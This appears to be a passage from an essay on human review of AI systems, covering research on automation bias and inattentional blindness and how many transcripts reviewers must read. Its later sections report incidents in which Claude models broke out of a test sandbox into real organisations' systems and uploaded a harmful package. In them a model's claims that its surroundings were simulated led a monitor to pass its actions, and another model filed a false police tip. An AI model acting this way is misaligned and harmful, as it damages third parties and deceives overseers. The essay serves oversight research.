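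The lenient version more closely resembles a pipeline miss, since in both cases poor work was judged too favourably. Teachers made their largest errors in this version, with either label. On this evidence, a company that replaced its AI's verdicts with a junior employee's would have no reason to expect the next reviewer to catch more.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they considered it competent, but this is doubtful. The teachers rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's in both versions, and they gave those ratings after choosing a mark, when they may have been justifying their choice. On average they were also slightly unwilling to let AI grade students at all. People can apparently be influenced by a machine without saying that they trust it.

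### Inspecting after a reliable robot

The teachers had a wrong verdict in front of them, whereas *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) studied errors of omission by measuring how many defects people caught after a machine had missed them. Forty-two students inspected 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half or slightly more worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects, and had to find any it had missed and remove any wrong marks.

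The robot's marks were in fact scripted. They were perfect for the first 240 images, but five of the 24 defects in the last 80 had no mark. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects (85%), and people working after the robot found 3.3 (66%).

The students who worked after the robot appeared to search as thoroughly as the other group. The images were blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers knew where each student had looked and for how long. In the blocks they compared, both groups uncovered around 90% of each image and took about the same time. Both said afterwards that they had worked hard and felt responsible for the result. Cymek and colleagues conclude that the students with the robot probably kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They cite a 2012 experiment in which people supervising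 an automated system opened the information that revealed an error but missed the error, and could not say afterwards what the information had been.

An activity log would therefore have shown nothing wrong. Such a log would probably also show nothing wrong when a reviewer scrolls through every line of a transcript that a monitor has already passed.

The experiment was small, with only five chances per person to catch a missed defect, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Students working alone met 24 defects in every 80 images, whereas those working after the robot had met no unmarked defect before the last block. The second group may have missed defects because unmarked ones were so rare, rather than because they trusted the robot. In practice the two causes occur together, because any machine that catches nearly everything makes the remaining targets rare.

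The robot still improved the overall result. Assuming the students left its correct marks in place, they and the robot together found about 22 of the 24 defects in the last block, compared with about 19 for a person alone. So adding a reliable machine can raise total detection while lowering the share of its misses that the human catches, and a company that looked only at the total would not notice the drop.

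### Alerts, all-clears and what they are worth

The wording and frequency of a machine's messages also affect what people miss. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) asked 152 people without medical training to look for cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. A simulated detection aid displayed its result beside each image. It correctly flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 normal images.

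Four separate groups saw different messages from the aid. Two groups saw a message only on images the aid flagged for cancer, while the other two also saw an all-clear on every other image. Within each pair, one group saw definite wording ("Cancer Present") and the other saw tentative wording ("Cancer Likely").

People missed more cancers when the aid had raised no alert, and this difference was larger when every image carried a message. An explicit all-clear seems to have discouraged searching more than the absence of a message did. The group that saw definite alerts only on suspect images missed the fewest cancers overall, with no measurable rise in false alarms. Contrary to the general pattern, the group that saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspect images missed more of the cancers with an alert than of those without one, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. No group worked without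 the aid, so the experiment can rank the four designs but can't show whether any of them was better than no aid.

Patterson and Kunar call the difference between images with and without an alert over-reliance, but some of it was justified. Of the 110 images with an alert, 18% contained a cancer, compared with 5% of the 190 without an alert. According to signal detection theory, a person who weighs misses and false alarms equally should therefore require evidence about four times as strong to report a cancer without an alert as with one. The participants shifted their thresholds in that direction, as an ideal reviewer would when a decent machine had not flagged a problem.

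This reasoning only works for problems that the machine can detect. The absence of an alert from an aid trained to find cancers is evidence about cancer, but a pass from a classifier trained to find leaked passwords is almost no evidence about whether an agent has faked its test results. A reviewer who relaxes because the password check passed will, for no good reason, require stronger evidence before flagging the anomalies that have no automated check, where a human is most needed.

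### Sweden's screening trial

People did worse in the laboratory studies whenever the machine was wrong, but in a large Swedish screening trial, readers using AI did at least as well as readers without it.

The trial, called MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022 to one of two reading procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the other, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas on the image, but the radiologist could see the marks only after finishing a first reading.

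Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that the AI-supported readers found 338 cancers and the standard readers 262. The two screened groups were almost equal in size and had nearly the same number of false positives (772 and 765). The AI-supported procedure needed 44% fewer readings.

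The final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. These are the closest available count of the cancers that screening misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

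Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as fewer missed cancers, 82 against 93. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The study was designed to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers, those that surface between screenings, by more than 20%, and it did show this. The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers do not fall. AI-supported readers found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer surfaced in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms in that time. Finding them early may still be a benefit, since most were small invasive tumours and there was no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer.

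Evidence from elsewhere points in the same direction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18% with AI support.

### What MASAI can say about omission

The trial provides good evidence against one kind of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's alarms. The radiologists were told to recall women with risk scores in the highest 1% unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of them.

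It provides much less evidence about what happens when the machine sees nothing suspicious. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, broke down the results for the first 40,000 women in the AI-supported group:

| Risk score | Radiologists per examination | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
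| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The six cancers in the first row are the clearest cases of a person catching what the machine rated as low risk. Calculating the conditional catch rate also requires the number of cancers that both the machine and the radiologist missed, but the published results do not divide the interval cancers by risk score. Readers could have become worse at catching cancers with low scores and still produced the same total, if the gains at high scores were larger.

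The trial's designers intended part of this effect. They showed radiologists the risk score from the start, expecting a low score to reduce false positives and a high score to reduce missed cancers. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team is now running the same AI on the control group's X-rays. The team can then compare how radiologists performed with and without AI support on examinations of equal risk, which should show how many cancers they missed because of low scores.

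### Why the machine helped there

MASAI's results differ from those of laboratory studies of automation bias partly because the researchers measured different cases. The laboratory studies measure performance on the cases the machine gets wrong, while MASAI measured performance on all cases, and a good machine gets most of them right. The circuit-board experiment showed both effects, since overall performance was better but people caught a smaller share of what the robot missed.

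The quality of the machine mattered too. Older detection software put similar marks on mammograms, but Lång and colleagues cite evidence that it raised false positives without finding more invasive cancers. The AI in MASAI gave its top score to 7% of examinations, which contained 85% of the cancers found, so radiologists could focus their second reading on the examinations most likely to show cancer.

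A radiologist also looked at every examination, including those with the lowest risk score of 1. The radiologists had information that the software lacked, because women could report symptoms such as a lump. About a quarter of recalls at scores 1 to 9 were due to reported symptoms, compared with under 3% at score 10. Giving reviewers extra information is a simple way to make their errors differ from the machine's. Most of the radiologists had years of experience, and they learned from follow-up tests which of their recalls had been right.

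The trial changed these features together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Some programmes keep the human and machine judgements separate instead. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read examinations without seeing the AI's results. Any examination above a set risk score went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than ordinary double reading. The radiologists never saw the score, so it could not have made them less careful, but they also lost any help it might have given them during the reading.

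The most important difference between reading mammograms and reviewing AI systems is that radiologists know what they are looking for. MASAI supports giving people a machine's risk scores when both are searching for the same well-understood target. It doesn't support sending people only the cases a machine flags, which the trial didn't do. Its results for breast cancer are also a poor guide to finding anomalies that neither the machine nor the human has seen before.

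### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

If a machine's verdict influences people, an obvious remedy is to have them reach their own first. They then have to examine the evidence, and the company gets a record of what they thought before seeing the machine's answer. Patterson and Kunar cite an earlier laboratory study by Kunar in which people detected cancer best when they read each mammogram unaided and only then switched on the detection aid. They did less well when the aid's marks were visible from the start.

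A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos supports the same conclusion for a different task, choosing healthier ingredients for meals. People still followed some wrong AI suggestions when they had to do some thinking, for example by deciding before they saw the suggestion, but fewer than when they saw the suggestion with an explanation straight away.

Reviewers have to make their own decision on each case before they see the machine's. Having done the job unaided in the past is not enough, as Vicente and Matute (2023) found in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples as diseased or healthy according to which of two colours was more common. A simulated AI gave good advice except on one type of sample, where it was always wrong. In the third experiment, 99 people classified 40 samples without help and then another 40 with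 the AI. Their error rate on the type the AI got wrong was 7% without help and 37% with it.

These people followed the AI even though the task was easy and they had just shown that they could do it. About 81% of all participants in the experiment said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, but this awareness wasn't enough to stop them following it either. Another 98 people, who started with the AI, kept making errors on a third of the critical samples after it was switched off, so people can also learn the wrong rule from a machine's mistakes.

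Judging a case before seeing the machine's verdict requires the reviewer to read every case in full, which is practical for a few important decisions but not for millions of transcripts. It also fails if the reviewer can guess the verdict. Someone whose queue contains only flagged items knows the monitor's verdict even if the screen hides its score. To keep the first judgement independent, a company would have to mix flagged and unflagged cases without revealing which were which.

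### Warnings and accountability

Telling people that a machine makes mistakes takes much less effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this on the same kind of tissue samples. In their first experiment, 175 students were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. The two figures mean the same thing, but stating the error rate did more to reduce students' willingness to follow bad advice. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias in AI also helped.

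The third experiment added a group that worked without any AI. People who had received both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than this group, so the warning prevented only some of the errors that the bad advice caused. Whether the AI had mistakenly called healthy tissue diseased or diseased tissue healthy made no significant difference. If this applies more widely, people find a mistaken all-clear about as hard to resist as a mistaken alarm.

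These warnings came just before a short task. A permanent notice at the top of a review screen probably wouldn't work as well after several months, when the reviewer has seen the machine be right thousands of times. Showing the machine's reasons is not a dependable alternative. Vicente and Matute cite a review that pooled many experiments and found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

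Accountability has had mixed effects. In the 1998 simulator study, telling pilots that they would have to justify their performance did not reduce their errors, although pilots who already felt more accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what students were accountable for. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not have this benefit.

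A general sense of responsibility is evidently not enough, since the students who inspected circuit boards after the robot felt responsible and still caught fewer of its misses. Reviewers have to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, including the cases they let pass. In most review jobs a supervisor can easily count how many cases someone closed and how quickly, but a missed anomaly usually leaves no trace in the figures. Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy therefore requires some way to discover misses, such as planting known errors in the work or asking a second person to reread a sample without seeing the first verdict.

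## Looking for one thing and missing another

A reviewer can miss an anomaly even when there is no automated verdict, because they are looking for something else. This failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on another task is called inattentional blindness. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it can occur in the first minute of a job, in people who are alert and doing the job well.

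*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines the term strictly. The object must be entirely unexpected, people must be able to do their assigned task without noticing it, and researchers must directly measure whether they noticed it. Once people suspect that something odd might turn up, they reserve some attention for it, which makes the task one of divided attention.

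Tests of memory and attention predict how well people divide their attention, but an analysis of 38 articles found that they hardly predict who will notice a truly unexpected object. *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities* reports that people who noticed the object in one task were barely more likely than others to notice it in a second. So when hiring, a company probably can't select reviewers for a general ability to notice the unexpected.

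### The gorilla video

In the best-known demonstration, *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed people a 75-second video of two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, each passing a basketball. Viewers counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, either a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit took five seconds to walk through the players. After the video, viewers answered increasingly direct questions about whether they had seen anything unusual.

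Of 192 viewers, 46% missed the event. Half saw a version with see-through players, which made everything harder to see, but 33% of those who saw the ordinary film also missed the event. In an extra version, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and six of twelve viewers still didn't notice it.

Simons and Chabris excluded anyone who lost count, and among the rest, noticing the gorilla was only weakly associated with counting errors. The people who noticed it had therefore not simply neglected their counting, and a supervisor who looked at the counts could not have told who had missed it.

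### Experts and lung scans

In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe tried the same idea on radiologists. Twenty-four of them searched five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report it, nor did any of 25 people without medical training.

Twelve of the twenty had looked straight at the gorilla, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, report an average looking time of about a third of a second. They class most of these misses as recognition errors, in which a person looks at a target but does not register what it is. As with the circuit-board inspectors, a record of where these radiologists looked would have made their search seem thorough.

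*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) used a real scan to test whether radiologists miss medically important abnormalities as well as artificial ones like the gorilla. Fifty radiologists marked lung nodules in a series of cases, the last of which also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and swollen lymph nodes. Of the fifty, 66% missed the mass and 30% missed the lymph nodes. Those who missed the mass found 58% of the nodules, compared with 60% for those who noticed it.

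Another 30 radiologists saw the same scan with a checklist of possible abnormalities, which included a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Only one of them (3%) missed the mass, and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. The mass was evidently easy to see for anyone looking for it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the second group viewed only two scans and did not have to click on every nodule. The results also come from just one patient's scan. But the 66% may be an underestimate. Any "yes" to a direct question about breast cancer counted as noticing the mass, and three of the 17 radiologists who said yes had answered no to at least one of the more general questions before it.

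### How far expertise helps

The medical studies that Hults and colleagues reviewed had conflicting results on whether experience helps, and most were too small to settle the question. The table shows four of them and an experiment on police officers that the review also describes.

| Unexpected object or event | Less experienced people who noticed | More experienced people who noticed |
|---|---|---|
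| Gorilla in a lung scan | 0% (no medical training) | 17% (radiologists) |
| Gorilla in a chest X-ray | 7% (residents) | 4% (anaesthesiologists) |
| Disconnected oxygen supply in a resuscitation video | 20% (basic or no training) | 30% (experts) |
| Patient's head moving during surgery | 83% (medical students) | 42% (anaesthesiologists) |
| Gun on a dashboard in a simulated traffic stop | 42% (police trainees) | 67% (experienced officers) |

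Experience helped most clearly with the gun, which police officers have good reason to look for. The opposite was true of the moving head. Hults and colleagues suggest that experts know which signs usually matter and concentrate on those, while students are less selective and so notice more of the rest.

Expertise probably helps mainly by adding to the things a person half expects to see. Even then, it may not help much if the person is looking for something else. Every radiologist knows what a breast mass is, but in the study by Williams and colleagues, neither years of experience nor specialising in chest imaging predicted who would report one.

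### An odd sentence in a written report

Nearly all of this research uses images or video, whereas transcripts are text. The closest match is *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021), which gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities, grade how serious these were and suggest a next step. In one report, the researchers had inserted an out-of-place sentence between two sentences about bones. For 44 physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead". For the other 46, it was a normal eye examination result stating that the pupils reacted to light, which no scan of the bones could show.

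Of the physicians who had the television line, 75% marked it or commented on it, compared with only 22% for the eye examination. Senior physicians did somewhat better than residents (61% against 43%), but with so few people the difference could be chance. Physicians who spotted the sentence rarely followed up on it. Some circled it, one drew a smiley face, and only one proposed contacting the radiology department.

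These figures probably understate how many people noticed, because Kates and colleagues never asked directly. A physician could have read the eye result, assumed it was a harmless clerical error and not mentioned it, especially since the form asked for abnormalities and the result was normal. So the 22% includes both physicians who didn't notice and physicians who noticed but chose not to mention it. Both have the same effect on a company that depends on reviewers' written feedback, but a different task or more attention to spare would address only the failures to notice. Reviewers who notice and keep quiet need a reason to write it down.

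### What makes people more likely to notice

People are much more likely to notice something unexpected when it resembles what they are looking for. The gorilla was black, and 58% of the people counting the black team's passes noticed it, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, found a larger difference when people counted how often black or white squares bounced off the edges of a display. An extra shape was missed by 29% of people when it was in the colour they were tracking and by 87% when it was in the colour they were ignoring.

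The written reports are consistent with this, even though the eye examination was much more like the rest of the text than the television line was. The physicians were looking for disease, and a normal eye result resembles the other normal findings that a busy reader passes over, so it was more like the ignored team than the counted one. An agent's harmful action would also resemble what the reader passes over if it were described in the same competent tone as the agent's routine steps.

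A lighter task also leaves more attention for surprises. In the gorilla study, 64% noticed the event while keeping a single count of passes, but only 45% did while counting bounced and thrown passes separately. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which surgeons watched a video of an operation with a swab left at the edge of the picture. Of those with no other task, 47% noticed the swab, compared with 8% of those counting instrument movements. About 90% of both groups noticed a stray suture in the centre. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* reports that experienced basketball players spotted the gorilla more often than novices, possibly because practice can make the main task lighter.

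Tools that help with the main task can make people more likely to miss other things. In another experiment from the review, surgeons steered a camera through a model of the head. With an ordinary display, 12 of 17 noticed a loose screw or a badly placed optic nerve. With an overlay that outlined the anatomy, they steered more accurately, but only one of 15 noticed either. Review software that highlights the passages relevant to each question might have a similar effect, although this is a guess based on a very different setting.

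In *Now or never*, Wood and Simons (2019) found that people who noticed an unexpected object did so soon after it appeared, and that keeping it in view two or three times as long barely changed the odds. Striking features can make an object much easier to notice, however. The Medical Republic's *Actually, you probably would see that gorilla* describes an experiment in which detection ranged from 21% for an object moving at the same speed as the dots people were counting to nearly 100% for one that moved five times faster and matched the counted colour.

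Keeping a second target in mind works well if it is the right one. Hults and colleagues cite a study by Garg and colleagues of MRI scans from 60 patients with known brain lesions. Routine readings had missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who knew to look for that kind of lesion found, on average, at least one lesion in 55.5 of the 60 patients.

Knowing in general that surprises happen helps much less. In 2010 Simons made a new gorilla video with two other unexpected events. Everyone who knew the original video spotted the gorilla, but only 17% noticed either of the other events, compared with 29% of people who had never heard of the original, according to Science 2.0. Simons also showed the new video to an audience of vision scientists. Most knew about the first video and still missed at least one of the new events, according to the University of Illinois.

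### Incidental findings are mostly the product of search

Radiologists report many incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan, such as a lung nodule in a patient with suspected pneumonia. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of diagnostic images contain an incidental finding.

Wu and Wolfe point out that radiologists rarely stumble on such findings, because they learn which ones to expect and may follow search routines designed to catch them. An incidental finding is therefore usually the result of a second, less prominent search, and isn't good evidence that attentive professionals notice problems spontaneously. A reviewer of AI transcripts who lacks a comparable list and routine can't expect to match the radiologists' record.

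People easily miss a secondary target if its description is broad, even when they know to look for it. Wolfe's laboratory asked people without medical training to look for three specific pictures and, at the same time, for anything in three categories such as animals, hats or fruit. The participants found the specific pictures easily but missed more than 30% of the items from the categories. A transcript reviewer might face the same problem when searching for one leaked password while also watching for "anything deceptive".

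### After the first problem turns up

Finding one problem makes people less likely to report a second. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, because the original explanation was that readers felt satisfied after finding something and stopped too early. If stopping early were the only cause, requiring everyone to read to the end would fix it.

In an eye-tracking study of chest X-rays that Wu and Wolfe describe, readers had looked at almost all of the second abnormalities they failed to report. They glanced at 35% without recognising them, and looked at another 58% for longer but apparently dismissed them. The proportions depend on the task. When non-experts searched for Ts among Ls, they had never looked at 38% of the targets they missed, the largest group. The researchers attributed a further 24% of misses to the first target taking up working memory.

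A reviewer who finds an insulting reply near the top of a transcript might read every remaining line and still miss a faked test result. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 review, warns that cases with several findings can draw attention away from smaller but important ones. It recommends a consistent search strategy, checklists and a second reader. For transcripts, one low-effort version would be to record the first problem, then reread the transcript for other kinds of problems.

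### What people take in without reporting it

The word "blindness" may overstate the failure. Most experiments rely on asking people whether they noticed anything unusual, and a person with a faint impression may well say no. Nartker and colleagues tested this with more than 25,000 participants.

In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared to one side for a fifth of a second. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told participants there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said they noticed nothing, 64% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is what we would expect if roughly a quarter of them knew the side and the rest guessed. In a later, larger experiment, even people who were highly confident that they had seen nothing did better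 than chance as a group.

The researchers also included trials without any extra object, and estimated from them that people had a strict threshold for saying yes. In an experiment where a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds, 71% of people shown the shape reported something, compared with 7% of people who weren't shown it. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people may doubt whether what they saw counts as unusual, or worry that reporting it will make them look inattentive to their assigned task. A grader with a quota has similar reasons not to report an anomaly.

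People who miss an object retain little information about it, though. When the shape stayed in view for five seconds, people who denied noticing it showed a sensitivity equivalent to about 55% correct on whether it was a circle or a triangle, and they could not reliably tell which side it had been on. The results describe groups, so they don't show that any particular person had a hidden memory of the object. Inviting reviewers to record weak suspicions should recover some anomalies they half noticed, but it can't recover most of what they missed. The researchers also knew what to ask about, which nobody does when the anomaly is new.

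### Ten rubric items and an eleventh problem

Suppose a grader scores a coding agent's transcripts against a rubric of ten fixed questions, such as whether the agent followed instructions, whether its code works and whether it explained its changes clearly. In one transcript, the agent opens a file of passwords it doesn't need, then goes back to its task and fixes the bug. The automated checks have passed the transcript, and none of the ten questions is about passwords.

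Going by the evidence, the grader will often miss the password step, and the scores won't show it, since all ten marks may be accurate. Another grader using the same rubric would probably agree with the marks, and the company might take this agreement as proof of careful reading. A miss is more likely if the rubric is demanding, if no item requires the grader to examine the part containing the password step, or if the grader has just found an ordinary bug. It is less likely if the rubric has a closely related item, such as whether the agent stayed within its assigned files.

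How often graders would miss it is much less certain. If they caught only 22% of such anomalies, the proportion who mentioned the eye examination, the reader in the earlier worked example who chose a promising 1% of records would expect about 0.2 extra catches instead of 0.63. A figure nearer 75% would be more plausible if the agent had broken into nonsense or quoted a television programme, but the anomalies companies worry about most tend to look like ordinary work.

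An obvious remedy is to add an eleventh item for anything else that seemed wrong. This takes little effort and lets graders record a weak suspicion, but it is unlikely to be enough. The anaesthesiologists and residents who reviewed the chest X-ray with a gorilla in it were told to highlight remarkable findings, and 95% of them did not report the gorilla. An item that names unnecessary access to passwords should work far better, as the checklist did for the breast mass, but somebody has to think of that problem in advance.

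Hults and colleagues recommend additional review by people with different expectations or goals, for whom the missed object would be relevant. In this case, a security engineer who was asked to check what the agent had touched would be more likely to catch the problem than a third reviewer with the same ten questions. It might also help to split the rubric between graders, so that each has fewer items to hold in mind, or to add a separate reading without any rubric, which would change the task more.

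These predictions are based on work with images and may not all hold for transcripts. People read text more or less in order, so they may look at a larger share of a transcript than of a scan, though graders who skim or search for keywords lose that advantage. Colour and position have no exact counterpart in prose. The physicians' reports were short, and each contained at most one misplaced sentence, whereas an agent's misconduct may consist of several steps that each look innocent on their own. Experienced graders have also seen strange transcripts before, so an oddity may surprise them less than a gorilla in a scan would surprise a radiologist.

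A company could test the rubric case directly by giving some graders a ten-item rubric and others a three-item one, planting one such anomaly in each grader's normal work, and asking afterwards whether they had seen it. Each grader could take part only once, because anyone who has learned about one planted anomaly will be looking for another.

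## Reading raw records with an open question

Instead of lengthening a rubric, reviewers can read without one. The most deliberate form of this open-ended reading is investigative reading, in which a person chooses which records to open, asks what happened in them, and changes the question whenever what they read leads them to a better one. For example, a reader might first ask why an agent spent three hours on a ten-minute job, discover that a server was down, and then ask what the agent did while it waited and whether other agents had done the same.

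Rubrics are useful because when graders answer the same ten questions, a company can average their scores and track the results from month to month. Two investigators may open different records and report unrelated findings. But an investigator can find a problem that nobody has thought to put in a rubric.

### How many records to read

The simplest way to choose records is at random. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all records, the chance that n random records include at least one example is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

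n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| How often the behaviour occurs | Random records needed for a 95% chance of meeting it | Full-time reading at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2½ years |

An auditor can also use the formula to work out what a clean result rules out. Someone who has read 300 random records and found nothing can rule out, with 95% confidence, only behaviours that occur in more than 1% of records. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts a week. If they picked them at random, they would have at least a 95% chance of seeing a given behaviour within a year only if it occurred in at least 1 in 870 transcripts.

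These figures are optimistic because a reader can see a behaviour without recognising it. With the catch rate of 0.7 from the earlier worked example, the number of records in the last row of the table rises to about 430,000. A minute per record is also far too little for a long agent session, which can contain more than 2,000 actions.

People need software to find rare behaviours in millions of records, but somebody has to tell it what to look for, whether that is a keyword, a pattern or a question that an AI model answers about each record. Anthropic's alignment researchers say of their case studies that once someone can point to an agent altering records or mislabelling a transcript, developers can measure similar failures.

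### How Anthropic's incidents came to light

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the news led Anthropic to ask whether its own records showed its model Claude ever reaching the internet from a test that should have been sealed off.

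The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find hidden information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, knew about it.

Anthropic began its review on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. On July 27 it told Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. The two it reached had noticed nothing. In one incident, a public software registry's security system had removed a harmful package about an hour after Claude uploaded it, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from its review.

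The evidence had been in the transcripts since April. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic explained in August that it monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

Finding these runs by random reading would have been slow, since a reader would have had to open about 55,000 of the 141,006 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six. (The formula above gives 70,000 because it allows the reader to draw the same run twice.) Choosing runs by test environment would have been much quicker, because the open connection was part of the environment and did not vary at random between runs. Someone who read a run or two from each environment, and asked whether that environment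 was really sealed as described in the instructions, might have found the fault in days. They would still have needed some luck, since a transcript shows an open connection only if the model happens to use it.

### What the first search left out

The July review relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. A scan of these transcripts found a fourth incident, from January, three months before the earliest of the first three.

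The staff who found the missing set had a different task from the July reviewers. They needed to give METR the right transcripts, so they had to ask which ones existed. In July, Anthropic had chosen a quick method because it had a great many transcripts and wanted to disclose incidents promptly.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Software first picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

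Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, so human reading could not have replaced this search. The search was possible because Anthropic by then knew what to look for. Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak test of the method, since a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. We also can't infer much from the result about problems that leave no sign of internet access.

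### When the model's explanation persuades the reader

Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, built on another Claude model, reads sessions after they end. It would probably have missed the case that worried the company most, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and this led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the written reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

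But hiding the reasoning doesn't always help. In another of the incidents, the same monitor would probably not have raised an alarm if the model hadn't eventually written that it had harmed a real company. Monitors Anthropic has since built catch this behaviour reliably, and the classifiers on its public models would have blocked all three cases. Anthropic leaves those classifiers off in hacking tests because they flag so much of what the tests require.

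The company's first account relied on the same written reasoning. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

In the second investigation, researchers reached a different conclusion because they asked instead whether Mythos 5 would have behaved differently with better evidence that the internet was real. They restarted the run from chosen points and edited what the model could see. Stronger hints made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier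 transcript, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

A human investigator could similarly ask a second reader to look at the actions and results before reading the model's explanation. The evidence for this comes from AI readers, so it may not apply to people.

Anthropic calls the pattern biased reasoning, meaning a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. The company had described such behaviour before but had not tracked it closely. After the incidents, it used classifiers to look for milder examples in training records and found them in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes. In the largest category for Mythos 5, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check something.

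At those rates, anyone who read between 70 and 175 random training episodes would have had a 95% chance of finding an example. That is a manageable sample, but the reader would also have had to notice a small evasion, consider it important and ask how common it was. A more alarming variety, in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, occurred in about 0.025% of episodes. A reader would have needed about 12,000 episodes to have the same chance of finding one.

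### A tip about an unsolved murder

Late on the evening of July 18, 2026, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's assignment was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

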